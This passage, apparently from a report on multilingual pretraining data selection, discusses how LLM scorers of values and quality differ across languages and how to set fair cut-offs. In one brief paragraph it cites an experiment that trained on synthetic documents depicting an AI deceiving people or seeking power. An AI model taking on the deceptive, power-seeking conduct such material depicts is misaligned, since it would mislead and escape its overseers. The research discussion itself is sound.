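Using the Hindi mix for both languages would also give a gap of 0.1, because Hindi pages score 0.1 lower in each genre. The choice of mix matters when the gap differs between genres. If Hindi forum posts scored 2.4 instead of 2.7, the gap would be 0.22 with the English mix and 0.34 with the Hindi mix. The developer should report both figures.

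The method depends on sorting pages correctly, and genre classifiers are less accurate in some languages than in others. The one used in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) had an F1 score of 77% on the five languages it was trained on and 66% on 11 others. Suppose a fifth of the pages classified as Hindi news are really forum posts. The average score for Hindi "news" would fall from 3.7 to 3.5, and the gap between English and Hindi news would appear to grow from 0.1 to 0.3. Since the developer already has English translations of the Hindi pages, it would be safer to sort those translations and the English pages with the classifier working in English.

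Genre is also a coarse category. Hindi news might cover more crime, which could explain the remaining 0.1. The developer can divide the pages by topic too, but the groups become tiny. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues used nine genres and 17 topics, which make 153 combinations, so a sample of 880 pages would average fewer than six pages per combination.

### Is the genre mix part of the culture?

The developer may have hidden a real cultural difference by forcing the Hindi share of forum posts to match the English share. Perhaps Hindi speakers write more forum posts because they would rather ask strangers for advice than read a columnist.

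The objection is right in principle, but whether it applies depends on why the mix differs, which can't be determined from the scores. Hindi newspapers might block crawlers or publish mainly through apps, in which case the shortage of Hindi news in the sample would have little to do with values. The South Slavic figures suggest that practical causes can have a large effect. The three languages with more than 70% news also have the three smallest corpora, perhaps because a small market supports news sites before it supports many shops and forums. Seven languages are too few to establish this, but it seems more likely than Bosnians valuing news twice as much as Croatians do.

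Showing that a difference lasts also does little to establish that it is cultural, because a stable market can keep the mix of genres stable. About 82% of the texts that Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues collected in 2024 were absent from a crawl two to three years earlier, yet promotional pages were more common in Slovenian, Croatian and Bulgarian in both crawls.

Both gaps are therefore worth reporting. The 0.5 gap is the overall difference between the Hindi and English pages a model would be trained on, while the 0.1 gap is how much Hindi and English writers differ when they write the same kind of page. If the genre mix is partly cultural, the cultural difference is larger than 0.1 but probably smaller than 0.5.

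### A language is not a culture

Even when pages have the same genre and topic, a remaining difference is between languages, and few languages are used by only one culture. Spanish pages come from Spain, Mexico, Argentina and many other countries, so the Spanish average can change because a crawler found more Argentine sites. Arabic has the same problem, since the Egyptian and Moroccan pages covered different topics.

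English may be the language that least represents a single culture. *AI becomes a top global concern*, by Zhang and Johnson, describes a poll by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Americans and Canadians were the most negative about whether AI would make society better, while Nigerians were the most positive, with Indians close behind. All four countries publish a great deal in English, so the average attitude to AI in English text depends on how many pages the crawl took from each.

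Closely related languages can also be mislabeled. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues note that FineWeb-2 has no Montenegrin section and that its Bosnian section is larger than its Serbian one, even though Serbian has more speakers. They suspect that the language identifier confuses the three. A score for "Bosnian" pages in that corpus may therefore partly reflect pages from Serbia.

Country labels help show whether a remaining difference is cultural. Propella-1 labels each document with the regions and countries it concerns, and the rubric warns against inferring these from the language. A Spanish-language article about Asian markets should get "East Asian", not "Latin American". These labels mainly describe the place a page is about, which may not be where its writer lives. A Mexican travel blog about Japan would be labelled Japanese, though the attitudes in it are Mexican. A web address ending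 in a country code such as .mx can indicate where the writer is from.

With labels for subject and origin, the developer can compare pages from different countries in the same language, and pages in different languages from the same country. Suppose American pages in English average 3.5, Indian pages in English 3.1, and Indian pages in Hindi 3.0. Most of the difference is then between countries rather than languages. The comparison is imperfect because Indians who write online in English may be richer or more urban than those who write in Hindi.

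### How local is the page?

A cultural difference should show up most in pages about local life. Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Value*, built a scale that could be used to check this. They had a language model label 14 million web documents for cultural specificity, or how closely the content depends on a particular place or culture.

| Level | Label | Examples |
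|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly localized | Regional news, restaurant reviews, descriptions of festivals |
| 2 | Mostly local or regional | National laws, regional business practices |
| 3 | Balanced local and global | Global issues explained through local examples |
| 4 | Global but contextualized | Business advice that assumes Western norms |
| 5 | Completely universal | Mathematics, formal scientific principles |

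A sixth label covers documents with too little context to judge.

If the Hindi pages score 0.6 lower than the English ones at level 1 and the same at level 5, the result fits a cultural explanation but supports it only weakly. An algebra lesson expresses few values in any language, so there may be nothing for the scorer to detect. It would be more informative if Hindi algebra lessons also scored lower, say by 0.4, because the cause would then probably be something other than culture, such as badly extracted text or a flaw in the translations.

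The developer should make this comparison within one genre if possible. Reference and educational pages make up 72% of the universal content in Varshney and colleagues' data, so moving from level 1 to level 5 usually means changing genre as well. Level 4 is also easy to get wrong, because a model that treats Western norms as the default may label business advice based on them as universal. Varshney and colleagues tested their scale mainly on English pages and say its usefulness in other languages remains to be shown.

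### Two kinds of authority

A single criterion can hide a difference in subject matter. Li and colleagues encountered this problem when they estimated how strongly each moral concern influenced the models' verdicts on their Reddit dilemmas and their Chinese test dilemmas. The estimates for authority differed between the two collections far more than the researchers had expected.

Li and colleagues read the dilemmas and found that the Reddit and Chinese collections were about different conflicts. The Reddit posts mostly involved family authority, such as parents' rules and trouble with in-laws, while the Chinese dilemmas mostly involved institutions, such as workplace hierarchies and professional ethics. Without reading them, a researcher could have concluded that authority means something different in Chinese culture.

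They split the authority rating into family authority and institutional authority. A model decided which kind each dilemma concerned, and the dilemma's existing authority score went into that column, with a zero in the other. Dilemmas that concerned both kept their score in both columns. Confucian ethics has separate names for the two duties, *xiào* for duty to family and *zhōng* for loyalty to institutions. Someone who starts from a Western questionnaire with a single "authority" category might not think to separate them.

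After the split, the results varied less between the collections, and the concerns predicted the models' verdicts slightly better. AUROC rose from 0.764 to 0.768 in English and from 0.778 to 0.782 in Chinese, so about four more of every 1,000 pairs of dilemmas came out in the right order. That gain is too small to prove much. The researchers found stronger evidence when they read the dilemmas.

For four of the nine models, changing the language of the dilemma reversed clearly more verdicts than changing the language of the reasoning, but only on the Chinese dilemmas. Li and colleagues also decline to call this difference cultural, because the two collections of dilemmas differ in more than their origin.

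A value rubric with a criterion such as "respect for authority" can have the same problem. If the English sample is full of family quarrels and the Hindi sample is full of complaints about officials, comparing their scores means comparing deference within families with deference to officials. The developer can give each kind of authority its own criterion, or compare only pages about the same kind of conflict.

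### Depictions of AI

Depictions of AI are a useful example because a scorer's results can be compared with evidence of real national differences. Cave and Dihal (2023) observe in *Imagining AI* that Hollywood dominates ideas about AI in the English-speaking West and beyond. Other cultures have imagined intelligent machines through their own religious, philosophical, literary and cinematic traditions. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Cave directs, describes the book as having 25 chapters, each covering a region or culture, and drawing on material from ancient philosophy to policy documents.

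The book gives good reason to expect differences between cultures, but a study of chosen works can't show how common each kind of story is on the web. Also, most research on the subject covers English-speaking countries, as *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) points out.

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, measured something closer to what a value scorer would. They collected 8,924 articles about AI, published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 newspapers and broadcasters in North America, China, India and the Middle East. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash stated the moral of each article and reduced it to a few keywords. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to have a cautionary keyword, such as "risk" or "accountability". Every article was in English, so neither translation nor the scorer's handling of different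 languages can explain the gap.

To check whether North American news is more negative about everything, Piper and Pearman had the models rate each article as negative, neutral or positive. The models also rated 4,000 articles that mentioned AI or matched the search by accident but were mainly about other subjects.

| Articles rated negative | North America | Other regions |
|---|---|---|
| About AI | 33% | 13% to 15% |
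| Mainly about something else | 41% | 15% to 25% |

When the researchers compared articles with the same rating, the gap in cautionary morals fell from 15.1 points to 5.0. They conclude that North American caution about AI is largely part of a wider habit of negative reporting.

This resembles the reweighting of the Hindi pages, and it may remove too much. The published versions of the rating question ask how the story represents AI, not how gloomy the story is. An article that portrays AI negatively will usually have a cautionary moral, so comparing only articles with the same rating removes much of the difference the study was meant to explain. The articles about other subjects don't resolve this if the models answered the same question about them. The 15.1 points are therefore easier to interpret than the 5.0.

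A regional difference in the news isn't necessarily cultural either, because the practices of a country's press can differ from the views of its people. Of the articles about AI from China, 42% came from *China Daily*, which is state-owned and writes largely for foreigners. The adjusted gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points whichever outlet the researchers left out, so no single outlet created it, but it could still reflect press practices.

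The choice of scorer also mattered. The odds of a cautionary keyword were about half as high with GPT-4o as with Gemini, a difference almost as large as the one between Chinese and North American articles. This didn't distort the comparison between regions, because Piper and Pearman ran both models on every article. If a developer had used GPT-4o for Chinese pages and Gemini for American ones, the measured difference between regions would have roughly doubled.

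Surveys provide a separate check. *Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (2026) gives these results from a poll in 32 countries:

| Region | Excited about AI | Nervous about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 39% |
| North America | 47% | 50% |
| Europe | 39% | 56% |

Europeans look more worried than North Americans here, but the order reverses when the question changes. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* reports a survey of nearly 14,000 people in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% in continental Europe. People can be nervous about what AI may do without thinking it has done much harm yet. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, 41% to 45% gave neutral or "don't know" answers.

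A developer who wants to compare scores with a survey has to find one that asked about the same thing, because even large surveys can leave opposite impressions. In September 2026, Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries. Five days earlier, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) had reported pessimism about jobs and inequality in a 37-country survey by the Pew Research Center.

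### What should a sound scorer find?

On this evidence, a descriptive score for warnings about AI should be higher for North American news than for Indian news, at least for articles like those that Piper and Pearman collected. The difference should stay about the same size if the developer translates both sets of articles into Hindi. If a scorer finds no difference at all, that is a reason to check whether it is fair.

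Hopes and fears need separate scores. The Asia-Pacific figures in the Ipsos poll add up to more than 100%, and Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) notes that the same people often feel both. A single scale from pessimistic to optimistic would give the same middle score to a page full of excitement and dread as to a page with little of either.

Caution about AI is also different from a story in which AI behaves badly. Piper and Pearman's cautionary keywords include "privacy", "fairness" and "transparency", which usually concern what companies and governments do with the technology. The synthetic documents in Tice and colleagues' training experiment showed an AI itself deceiving people or seeking power. American news could contain far more warnings than Indian news but no more stories of AI behaving badly. A developer worried about what a model learns from such stories therefore needs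 a criterion for the AI's own conduct.

National patterns should be weaker where people in different countries discuss the same stories. A Hindi review of *The Terminator* describes an American film, so a descriptive score should record the film's murderous machine just as it would for an English review. National differences should be easier to find in local fiction, or in news about a country's own hospitals and schools.

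A scorer could also match the surveys by relying on national reputations instead of the text. The developer can test for this by changing only the names in an article. If a report about a hospital chatbot in Boston gets a more optimistic score when "Boston" is changed to "Shanghai", the scorer is adding a national difference that isn't in the text.

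## What should be done with the scores?

Scores matter once a developer uses them to decide which pages to keep. Suppose the developer wants pages that score at least 3.5 from the invented English and Hindi pages used earlier. There are equal numbers of pages in each language, and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8. The English pages average 3.4 in English and 3.9 in Hindi translation. The Hindi pages average 3.6 in Hindi and 2.9 in English translation.

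| Policy | English cut-off | Hindi cut-off | English pages kept | Hindi pages kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for the raw marks | 3.5 | 3.5 | 45% | 55% |
| Hindi marks corrected to the English scale | 3.5 | 4.2 | 45% | 23% |
| English marks corrected to the Hindi scale | 3.0 | 3.5 | 69% | 55% |
| Equal shares | 3.5 | 3.7 | 45% | 45% |

The developer corrects Hindi marks to the English scale by subtracting 0.7, the language effect on the Hindi pages. This has the same result as raising the Hindi cut-off to 4.2. The developer corrects English marks to the Hindi scale by adding 0.5, the language effect on the English pages. This has the same result as lowering the English cut-off to 3.0.

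The four policies therefore differ only in how much higher they set the Hindi cut-off than the English one. The difference is 0 with a single cut-off, which treats the whole score gap of 0.2 as real, and 0.2 with equal shares, which treats the whole gap as bias. The corrections make it 0.7 or 0.5, because the translated pairs suggest that the scorer rates Hindi documents too high, and that this bias was hiding a real difference in favour of English.

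### One cut-off for every language

A single cut-off leaves both the scorer's bias and any real difference in place. In the example, it keeps more Hindi pages than English ones, although the Hindi pages score lower whenever both sets are in the same language. It suits a developer who wants a fixed standard and has shown that the scorer treats the two languages alike, especially near the cut-off.

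Without that evidence, a score such as 3 or 3.5 means little. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) had three language models rate web pages in 35 languages for educational value, using one English rubric, and trained small classifiers on each model's ratings. The classifiers ranked pages very similarly, with rank correlations above 0.87, but the one trained on Gemma's ratings consistently scored pages higher than the one trained on Mistral's, which scored them higher than the one trained on Llama's. Ali and colleagues concluded that a rule such as "keep everything at 3 or above" is not generally valid without extensive testing, and used percentiles instead.

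Their evidence compares scorers, but score levels can shift between languages in the same way. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained a quality classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and ran it on French pages. It ranked the pages much as a classifier trained on French did (correlation 0.88), but its scores were so low that 0.027, on a scale from 0 to 1, was enough to put a French page in the top tenth. A cut-off of 0.5 would have removed nearly all the French text.

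### A fixed share from each language

Keeping the same share of each language's pages removes any bias that shifts all of a language's scores by the same amount. The developer doesn't need translations or an estimate of the bias. But this method also removes any real difference between the languages' averages. If the Hindi pages truly contain less of what the rubric rewards, the developer still keeps 45% of them.

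Sometimes a separate cut-off for each language is the only option. *Apertus* trains a toxicity classifier for each language on labelled examples in that language, and mentions an extra set of comments about sexuality for Chinese. A score of 0.8 from the Polish classifier is not necessarily equivalent to a 0.8 from the French one, so a common cut-off would hardly have worked. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) also uses a separate classifier for each language, for quality rather than toxicity, to avoid carrying biases specific to one language into another.

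The share of documents kept need not be the same in every language. Messmer and colleagues kept 10% of the Chinese, German and French documents in their main experiments, but 56% of the Arabic and 65% of the Danish, to leave about 70 billion tokens in each language. As a result, an Arabic page that scored slightly below the Arabic median was kept, while a German page that outscored 85% of German pages was dropped. This is a reasonable way to get enough Arabic text, but the larger share is not evidence that Arabic pages are better or worse.

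Fixed shares work less well for filtering out harmful text. Suppose 2% of the pages in one language and 12% in another are toxic, and a perfect scorer ranks the toxic pages as the worst in each. If a developer removes the worst 5% from each language, the first will lose 3% of its pages even though they are harmless, while toxic pages equal to 7% of the original total will remain in the second. A fixed share suits a developer who mainly wants enough good text in every language, but not one who has promised to limit how much harmful text gets through.

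The developer can also decide which pages pass and, separately, how much of each language the model reads. In the *MuRating* corpus (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), Malay made up only 0.02% of the non-English tokens. After keeping the top tenth of each language, the researchers sampled the smaller languages more heavily, which raised Malay to 2.62% and cut Russian from 14.29% to 8.08%. So a strict standard doesn't have to leave a language almost absent from training, although the model may see the same few pages many times.

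No cut-off corrects for the norms in a rubric. In the earlier Indonesian example, a scorer gave a 4 to pages praising independence from one's parents and a 2 to pages praising obedience, and 55% of the Indonesian pages praised independence. Keeping the top 45% of pages in each language would treat English and Indonesian equally, but it would remove every page that praises obedience.

### Correcting the marks from translated pairs

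A correction from translated pairs removes the average language effect and keeps the content difference. It is the best of these policies when the developer wants real differences to count and the translations are sound. If a translator changed the marks, that change becomes part of the correction.

Zhou and colleagues tested the simplest version on their translated answers in 23 languages. They gave each language its own offset, which is equivalent to giving it its own cut-off, and this reduced the gap in acceptance rates between languages by an average of 60.9%. Offsets can't correct the uneven spread of scores or the shifts in particular answers.

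Subtracting a constant from the Hindi marks can go wrong when the scale is compressed, as in the earlier example, where the Hindi mark is 1.86 plus 0.6 times the English mark. A 3.5 in English corresponds to a 3.96 in Hindi, and a Hindi cut-off of 3.96 keeps the correct 23% of pages. The same pages average 0.7 higher in Hindi than in English, so a developer who subtracts that constant is in effect setting the Hindi cut-off at 4.2. Because the Hindi marks have a standard deviation of only 0.48, this keeps 11% of pages, about half as many as it should.

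Setting the cut-off by counting pages is safer than subtracting an average. If 23% of a Hindi sample scores at least 3.5 in English translation, the developer can set the Hindi cut-off at the score that 23% of the same pages reach in the original. This works whether the Hindi scale is shifted, compressed or both.

Separate cut-offs also require knowing each page's language. Many pages mix languages, and a website owner who knows about the filter can exploit this. When Zhou and colleagues put an English frame around Hindi text and applied the English cut-off, the share accepted rose from 50% to 75%.

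### Which scale should be the reference?

The same four averages support either correcting the Hindi scores to the English scale or correcting the English scores to the Hindi scale. The first correction keeps 45% of the English pages and 23% of the Hindi pages, while the second keeps 69% of the English pages and 55% of the Hindi pages.

Most of the contrast is a difference in strictness. A mark of 3.5 is harder to reach in English, so using the English scale sets a higher bar for everybody. To see what else differs, suppose the developer has room for exactly half of all the pages and moves the cut-off until that many pass:

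| Reference scale | Cut-off | English pages kept | Hindi pages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.15 | 62% | 38% |
| Hindi | 3.75 | 57% | 43% |

The results are now much closer. They still differ because the language effect was 0.7 on the Hindi pages but 0.5 on the English ones. If it had been 0.6 on both, the two scales would have selected the same shares.

Translated pairs can't show which scale is right or how good a page has to be to be kept, so the developer has to decide. A sensible basis for choosing the scale is how the cut-off was set. If the developer chose 3.5 by reading English pages and judging that those below it weren't worth keeping, the cut-off belongs to the English scale, and the Hindi scores should be converted to that scale. If native speakers scored pages by the same rubric and the scorer's Hindi scores matched theirs better than its English scores did, that would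 be a reason to use the Hindi scale. A developer who uses the English scale only because the rubric is in English should at least say so, since in this example the choice more than doubles the share of Hindi pages kept.

### Scoring everything in English translation

The developer could instead translate every page into English and score the translations. On average this gives the same result as correcting to the English scale, with 45% of the English pages and 23% of the Hindi ones passing. The advantage is that translation corrects each page separately. If the scorer inflates the scores of Hindi essays about family life but not Hindi news, applying the same correction to every Hindi page would lower the news scores too much.

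Translation also loses whatever English can't express, such as levels of politeness or the force of a word like *durhaka*. And it creates a new difference, because the English pages are originals and the Hindi ones are translations. A scorer that gives translated prose lower scores will penalise every language except English. Having the model that translated the other pages reword the English ones would make the comparison fairer.

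The largest obstacle to scoring documents in translation is the computing time it takes. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, translated a random 0.1% of the text in the hundred largest languages of FineWeb-2. This sample of about 5 million documents took about 750 hours of computing on high-end graphics chips. At that rate, translating all the text would take about 750,000 hours, more than 20 times what they used to train all their language models. Scoring in translation is therefore better suited to a sample, or to producing labels for training a scorer that needs less computing, than to a whole corpus.

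### Training the scorer to treat translations as equal

A developer can also try to remove the bias from the scorer, so that its scores don't need correcting afterwards. Chen and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company ByteDance, took this approach with a scorer that covers English and 17 other languages.

They began with 300,000 pairs of English texts and four English raters. One was GPT-4o, which they asked to choose the text with more educational value. The others were existing quality filters called AskLLM, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. For each pair, they calculated how strongly the raters as a group preferred text A to text B, and trained a scorer to reproduce these preferences through a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

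probability that A beats B = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

If three of the four raters prefer A, the target probability is 0.75, and the two scores should differ by about 1.1.

GPT-4o then translated the texts, and Chen and colleagues carried the English preferences over to the translations. In 150,000 pairs both texts were in the same language, and in another 150,000 they were in different languages. For example, if A beat B with a probability of 0.75 in English, A in Arabic should beat B in Spanish with the same probability. The mixed pairs help to put the languages on the same scale, because a scorer that added a point to everything in Arabic would get many of them wrong.

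A further 75,000 pairs contained the same text in two languages. The scorer should have no preference between them, and during training it paid a penalty for scoring them differently:

penalty = −log σ(score in language 1 − score in language 2) − log σ(score in language 2 − score in language 1)

total loss = loss on the preferences + 0.5 × average penalty

The penalty is smallest, at 1.39, when the scores are equal. It rises to 1.45 when they differ by half a point, 1.63 when they differ by one and 2.25 when they differ by two, so training pushes much harder against large differences than small ones. A scorer that gave every text the same score would also minimise the penalty, so the preferences have to stay in the loss.

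On 10,000 documents in several languages, this scorer's scores matched across translations better than those of a scorer trained without the mixed and same-text pairs. But the training and the test both relied on translations, so the result doesn't show that the scorer handles pages originally written in Arabic equally well.

### Marking one text or comparing two?

Chen and colleagues compared texts instead of marking them individually because they expected small changes of tone in translation to affect marks more than rankings. To test this, they translated 200 pairs of English texts into Arabic and another 200 pairs into Spanish. GPT-4o judged the originals and the translations in two ways, by marking each text from 1 to 10 and by choosing the better text in each pair. They told it to ignore the language and averaged its repeated judgments.

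The scores for single texts differed a good deal between languages, mostly for middling texts that scored between 3 and 6, while the comparisons hardly changed. This is a good reason to collect comparisons when building a training set, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o is free of language bias. Both texts in a pair were in the same language, so any bonus for Arabic would have cancelled out. A cut-off needs a single score for each page, and the mixed-language and same-text pairs put those scores on a common scale.

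Even then, Chen and colleagues kept the top tenth of each language rather than using one cut-off for all. With the score of the Chinese pages they kept set at 1, the Indonesian pages scored 0.996, the Spanish 0.922, the Japanese 0.743 and the Tagalog 0.690. They suggest that poor translation into Japanese and Thai explains part of this difference, but the Thai pages scored as high as the Spanish. The pages may differ in quality, or some bias may have remained after the training. Pairs of documents translated in both directions would help to separate these explanations.

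Language models trained on the selected text did better than models trained on text from other filters. Across 18 languages, their average test score was 51.0, compared with 49.2 for text chosen by a similar scorer that learned from GPT-4o's comparisons of multilingual pages. Chen and colleagues also tried the opposite direction, translating pages from other languages into English for the raters to judge, and that version scored 50.0. They attribute the first version's higher score to the wider range of topics and styles in English text. But many of the tests were translated from English, which may favour English-based selection. On exam questions adapted to particular countries, the two versions scored almost the same, at 32.0 and 31.9.

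### Learning from pages in their own language

Sabolčec and colleagues, at the Swiss university EPFL, started with pages in each language. They had a language model translate the 5 million documents into English, with instructions to preserve the style, the formatting and even the mistakes. Two existing English quality classifiers, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, scored the translations. The researchers then used a multilingual encoder to turn the original text into numbers, and trained a small network to predict the scores from those numbers. They also added about a million English documents to the training data.

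In the invented example, this network would learn to give the Hindi pages an average of 2.9 instead of 3.6. It approximates scoring everything in English, but needs no translation once trained. It also learns from original pages, whereas the scorer of Chen and colleagues learned every language except English from translations. But the EPFL method has no penalty for scoring two translations differently, so any agreement between languages has to come from the encoder and the labels.

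The network separated synthetic encyclopedia articles from ordinary web pages even in languages missing from its training data, but it gave lower scores overall in those languages. A single cut-off for all languages would therefore have penalised them for being missing from the training data. Sabolčec and colleagues avoided this by keeping the top-scoring tenth of documents in each language.

They also tested whether English criteria reduced the resulting models' regional knowledge. They used INCLUDE, a set of exam questions with regional content, and CulturalBench, which has questions about cultures around the world.

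| How the researchers selected the text | INCLUDE, small models in four languages | CulturalBench, larger multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on good examples from many languages | 35.3% | 61.4% |
| English classifier adapted with translations | 36.0% | 61.6% |
| English classifier adapted with English text only | 35.3% | 59.3% |

The adapted classifier did as well as the one built from many languages. Its result on INCLUDE is slightly more impressive than it looks, because the other classifier had INCLUDE questions among its good examples. Training on English text alone seems to have lowered the CulturalBench score by about two points.

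The results are reassuring, but they can't rule out a bias. The larger model had already read 9.5 trillion tokens before the researchers gave it 63 billion selected ones, less than 1% of that amount, so even a badly skewed selection might have had little effect. Adaptation also moved the scores for individual countries in both directions, raising China's from 54% to 58% and lowering Japan's from 79% to 72%. The Brazilian scores of 36% and 40% match 9 and 10 correct answers out of 25, which suggests that each score is based on very few questions.

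More importantly for values, these tests measure only what a model knows about a culture. A filter could keep every factual article about arranged marriage in India and drop every essay that defends the practice, and a model trained on the remaining documents would still do well on CulturalBench.

### Judges that agree with themselves

Other researchers have trained or prompted large language models to judge more consistently across languages. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares judges that score from 1 to 5 and were trained in English, Spanish, Basque or all three. For one Llama-based model, training in all three languages instead of only English cut the average squared error in Basque from 1.82 to 1.06, but raised it in English from 0.81 to 0.93. That looks like a good tradeoff for a multilingual filter, but squared error combines bias with random mistakes, so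 the Basque scores might still be too high or too low on average.

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o often prefers machine-translated text. They trained a judge to ignore whether text was machine-translated, and its accuracy on multilingual tests improved. Similar training could complement the method of Chen and colleagues, because their scorer learned from so much translated text. But accuracy here means how often the judge chooses the better of two answers, and a judge can do that well in every language while using a different scale in each.

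Verdicts can also agree across languages and still be wrong. Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, had a model judge the same answer in several languages, then showed it its own conflicting verdicts and reasons and asked it to reconsider, for up to three rounds. On a test about story endings, this raised accuracy from 74.5% to 78.8% and increased agreement between languages. A simple majority vote across languages was unreliable, and on a test of cause and effect it lowered accuracy from 58.6% to 49.0%.

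Fu and Lu take this as evidence that different languages bring out different correct judgments. Part of their argument is weak because they count how often at least one language gives the right verdict. When the verdict can only be "correct" or "incorrect", any disagreement guarantees that at least one language is right, and four random guesses would include a right one 94% of the time. The gains from reconsidering are better evidence, and they suggest that a developer shouldn't assume the English verdict is the one to copy. The method is too slow for a whole corpus but could improve the labels for a small classifier. It is less promising for moral verdicts, where there may be no correct answer to converge on.

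### Whose preferences does the scorer learn?

Both Chen and colleagues and Sabolčec and colleagues deliberately transfer English criteria to other languages. This is fairly easy to defend for educational quality, because a clear explanation of photosynthesis should still be clear in Indonesian. Turki and colleagues explicitly assume that quality depends on information and coherence rather than subjective preference, but they admit that their classifiers may partly have learned formatting that their good examples share across languages.

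Even scores for educational quality depend on judgment. Trained annotators marked 511 English documents on a six-point scale for Ali and colleagues. A majority agreed on the mark for 78.5% of the documents, and for a few the marks were more than three points apart. AskLLM, one of the four raters behind Chen and colleagues' scorer, also rejects text with harmful, racist or sexist content, so an English-language view of what is harmful went into a score that is supposed to measure quality. Chen and colleagues add that their scorer is weaker on stories and creative writing, where much of a culture's moral thinking appears.

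For values, the transfer is much harder to justify. Suppose there are two versions of the blog post about the son whose father asked him to help run the family's shop. He stays in one and leaves for the job in the other, and in both he concludes that he did the right thing. If three of four English raters prefer the version in which he leaves, Chen and colleagues' method would train the scorer to give that version a 0.75 probability of being preferred in Arabic, Indonesian and Thai as well. The penalty would then discourage the scorer from departing from that probability in any language. The scorer could pass every translation test and still apply one group's view of family duty to the whole corpus.

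Whether this transfer is a fault depends on the kind of score. If the raters compare how strongly each version tells a grown child to give way to a parent, the answer shouldn't change with the language, and the transfer is what the developer needs. If they apply a fixed standard, the transfer is also correct, but the developer has to state the standard and defend it. If they judge each version by local standards, the transfer is wrong. The developer would then need preferences from Indonesian readers for pages written for Indonesians, and should apply the penalty only to versions meant for the same audience.

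Sabolčec and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They conclude that adaptation adds no regional or cultural bias if the English classifier and the encoder have none. They also suggest using the method for toxicity filters, where that condition is much less likely to hold.

### Does making languages alike erase culture?

Training a model to treat languages alike may damage what it knows about the cultures behind them. Han, Agrawal and Briakou tested this on Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, using four methods that make it handle other languages more like English. They measured shared knowledge with exam questions that have the same answer everywhere. They measured local knowledge with questions whose answers depend on the country, and removed the country's name so that the model had to infer it from the language. For example, when asked in Korean for the emergency number,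 the model should give the Korean one.

All four methods improved the average score on the shared questions and lowered it on the local ones. The method with the largest gain, which directly trains the middle of the network to represent translations similarly, added 2.3 percentage points on the shared questions. Another, which trains the model to answer in the language of the question, added 1.9 points but lost 3.4 on the local questions. Ordinary training on translated instructions added only 0.9 points but lowered the local score the least. The methods also made the models more likely to choose the American or British answer to a question in another language.

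Han and colleagues recovered some of the lost knowledge by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity that pushed it towards local answers. In one model, the score on local questions rose from 46.9% to 48.1%. The technique worked best in the deeper layers of the network, where it didn't reduce shared knowledge. But the models that had been made most alike across languages recovered less, and Han and colleagues conclude that part of the loss is permanent.

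The analogy to scorers holds only in part. Guessing a country from the language helps a model answer a question about emergency numbers. But a scorer shouldn't do this when it gives a descriptive score or a fixed-standard verdict, and even for a local-standard verdict the developer should name the audience. Losing the habit might improve a scorer. A scorer can also read the document it is scoring, while Gemma had to answer from memory.

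The finding matters more where a scorer needs local knowledge to understand a page, as with the meme about New Year in Cologne that only the German raters recognised as hateful. If training for equal scores weakened that knowledge, the scorer could become more consistent by misreading such pages in every language. The risk is probably smaller for the EPFL classifier, because Sabolčec and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and trained only the small network on top of it, whereas Chen and colleagues also retrained the encoder. Nobody appears to have measured this loss in a value scorer. A developer could measure it by asking native speakers to describe the values in a few hundred pages from their own country, then checking whether the scorer agrees with them less after the training than before.
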